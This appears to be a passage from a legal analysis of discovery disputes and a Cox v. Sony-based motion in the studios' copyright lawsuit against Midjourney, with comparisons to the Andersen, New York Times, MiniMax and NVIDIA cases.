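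The studios' claims have no such limit, so the two outcomes are consistent. Judge Cisneros also let the artists try again if they could explain how the other datasets' content would help them answer Midjourney's fair-use defence. In January 2026, they asked to amend their complaint, saying discovery had revealed more copying by Midjourney.

By then, Midjourney had largely finished handing over the LAION data it had to produce, on hard drives and through Google's cloud service, according to the two sides' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). It had also made its source code available for inspection. The artists were having more trouble with Stability AI, which had given them about 100 terabytes of data in more than 260,000 files without an index. Stability replied that it normally kept the data that way. The manifest in the studios' case should prevent the same problem.

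The artists also wanted to know how Midjourney had selected its training images. In a December 2025 letter to the court, *Andersen et al. v. Stability AI Ltd., et al* (Saveri, Dunning and colleagues, 2025), they asked for the name, purpose and settings of every filter Midjourney had applied to the LAION data. They argued that filters favouring high-quality pictures could show that Midjourney had deliberately sought copyrighted work. They also accused the company of detecting watermarks, which often identify a picture's owner, and training on the pictures anyway.

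Midjourney called that accusation "exactly wrong". It said the artists' written question asked about how it trained its models, not about every filter, and that it had already produced documents naming the filters. The public copy of the letter hides many relevant details, so it does not show which account of the watermark filter is right.

The studios could face the same gap, because a complete set of training images shows what Midjourney used but not necessarily what it rejected or why. If Midjourney had, for example, removed a million pictures with watermarks but kept 50,000 pictures of Spider-Man, the studios would want the filter settings and any emails about those settings, as well as the images.

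### Whether the different burdens are justified

The two sides have to disclose very different amounts:

| Evidence | Midjourney | The studios |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Samples of subscribers' jobs for each character group, and details of every matching public job | The prompts behind the images in their complaints, and the other outputs returned with them |
| Training data | Complete datasets for the image models from v4 to v8 and the video model | Documents sufficient to show the training of AI that makes consumer images or video featuring the asserted works |
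| Proof of completeness | Signed certifications, lists of eligible jobs, a manifest and a sworn declaration | The lawyers' signature that federal rules normally require on discovery responses |

When Midjourney asked for more time in October 2025, it called the burden of discovery "manifestly asymmetrical". It could now add that the studios will see every picture used to train its recent models, while Midjourney may learn nothing about a model that a studio trained for its own staff.

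The studios can fairly answer that they are suing over Midjourney's copying, so the court needs to know what Midjourney copied and what its service produced. Much of that information exists only in Midjourney's database. Midjourney also agreed to all three procedures, and a computer can do most of the searching, sorting and copying. Finding every use of AI at three entertainment groups would take far more human work.

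Judge Wang drew a similar distinction in New York between records of what the product in the lawsuit had done and other records. She let the New York Times withhold its ChatExplorer entries, while OpenAI had to produce about 250 times as many logs of its product's activity.

The number of documents is also a poor measure of the burden. By January 2026, the eight artists in *Andersen* had produced more than 24,600 documents, about five times as many as Midjourney's 4,944. But Midjourney's count did not reflect the size of the datasets it had handed over separately.

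These arguments justify a large difference in how much evidence each side must hand over. They are weaker grounds for withholding even a short list of the studios' internal models, when Midjourney has to provide an inventory of petabytes of images. The stronger objection to such a list is still Judge Richlin's view of its relevance.

The studios also have much better ways than Midjourney to check what they receive. Tushnet mentions no list of all the studios' AI projects in her account of the June order, so Midjourney may have to trust each studio's decision about which projects were "intended for consumers". A studio could reduce that problem by giving Midjourney's lawyers a sworn list of its image and video models, with one line on who used each and where the outputs appeared. Midjourney could then challenge a doubtful classification without seeing the training data.

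Judge Kronstadt's questions at the August hearing suggest he may consider the studios' records more relevant than Judge Richlin did. If so, the agreements Midjourney signed are a practical model for a limited order.

### Midjourney's motion after *Cox*

In July 2026, Midjourney also asked Judge Kronstadt to reject the studios' contributory infringement claim as a matter of law, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026).

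The motion relies on the Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because it kept serving customers it knew were pirating music. The Court ruled that a company is not liable for serving known infringers unless it intended them to infringe. A company shows that intent by encouraging infringement or by offering a service tailored to it.

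This weakens the studios' original claim, which relied partly on Midjourney knowing about the infringement and materially helping it. But Midjourney's argument about a lack of evidence, which Mealey's reported, fits awkwardly with its request for judgment on the pleadings. To rule on that request, Judge Kronstadt must assume that the studios' factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would amount to contributory infringement.

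Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reported that the studios replied in August that Midjourney had misread *Cox*, which they said still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. They said their complaints contained many allegations of such intent. MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) reported that they also pointed out that the motion did not address vicarious infringement. That claim depends on control and profit, so it could survive even if Midjourney wins the motion.

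In its reply on 25 August, Midjourney said the studios were relying on weak inferences and other people's conduct. MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026) quotes Midjourney's argument that none of this amounted to "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement.

OpenAI had already used *Cox* successfully, but without a ruling on whether its argument was right. The New York Times dropped its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). Judge Stein then dismissed the claim and denied OpenAI's motion as moot, because the news publishers had agreed to the relief OpenAI sought (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026). The newspaper evidently thought its claim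 was no longer worth defending, but the studios' allegations are different.

The studios' lawsuit against MiniMax is a closer comparison. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that the court let the contributory claim continue because MiniMax had allegedly advertised its video generator with the studios' characters, including through paid partnerships on Instagram. Midjourney's Explore page shows subscribers' pictures of such characters, but that is less direct encouragement than paying for advertisements that feature them.

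A service's design can also matter to a contributory infringement claim. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* describes a lawsuit over books in which the court refused to dismiss such a claim against NVIDIA. NVIDIA's software toolkit allegedly included scripts that downloaded a dataset containing the books. Midjourney can answer that its service has no comparable feature for copying the studios' films and that people use it to make all kinds of pictures.

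The studios' best allegation may be that Midjourney removed the blocks on animating Warner Bros. characters and then advertised "fewer blocked jobs". This was a deliberate act, whereas Cox had only failed to cut off its customers. But Midjourney could have removed the blocks for another reason, such as complaints that they also stopped harmless images. Removing a safeguard is also not quite the same as encouraging people to infringe.

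Even if Midjourney wins the motion, it will have to produce the samples and training data, because both are relevant to the claim that it directly infringed the studios' copyrights. PayAuthors reported on 17 October that the motion was still pending, and there was no sign of a ruling by 5 December.
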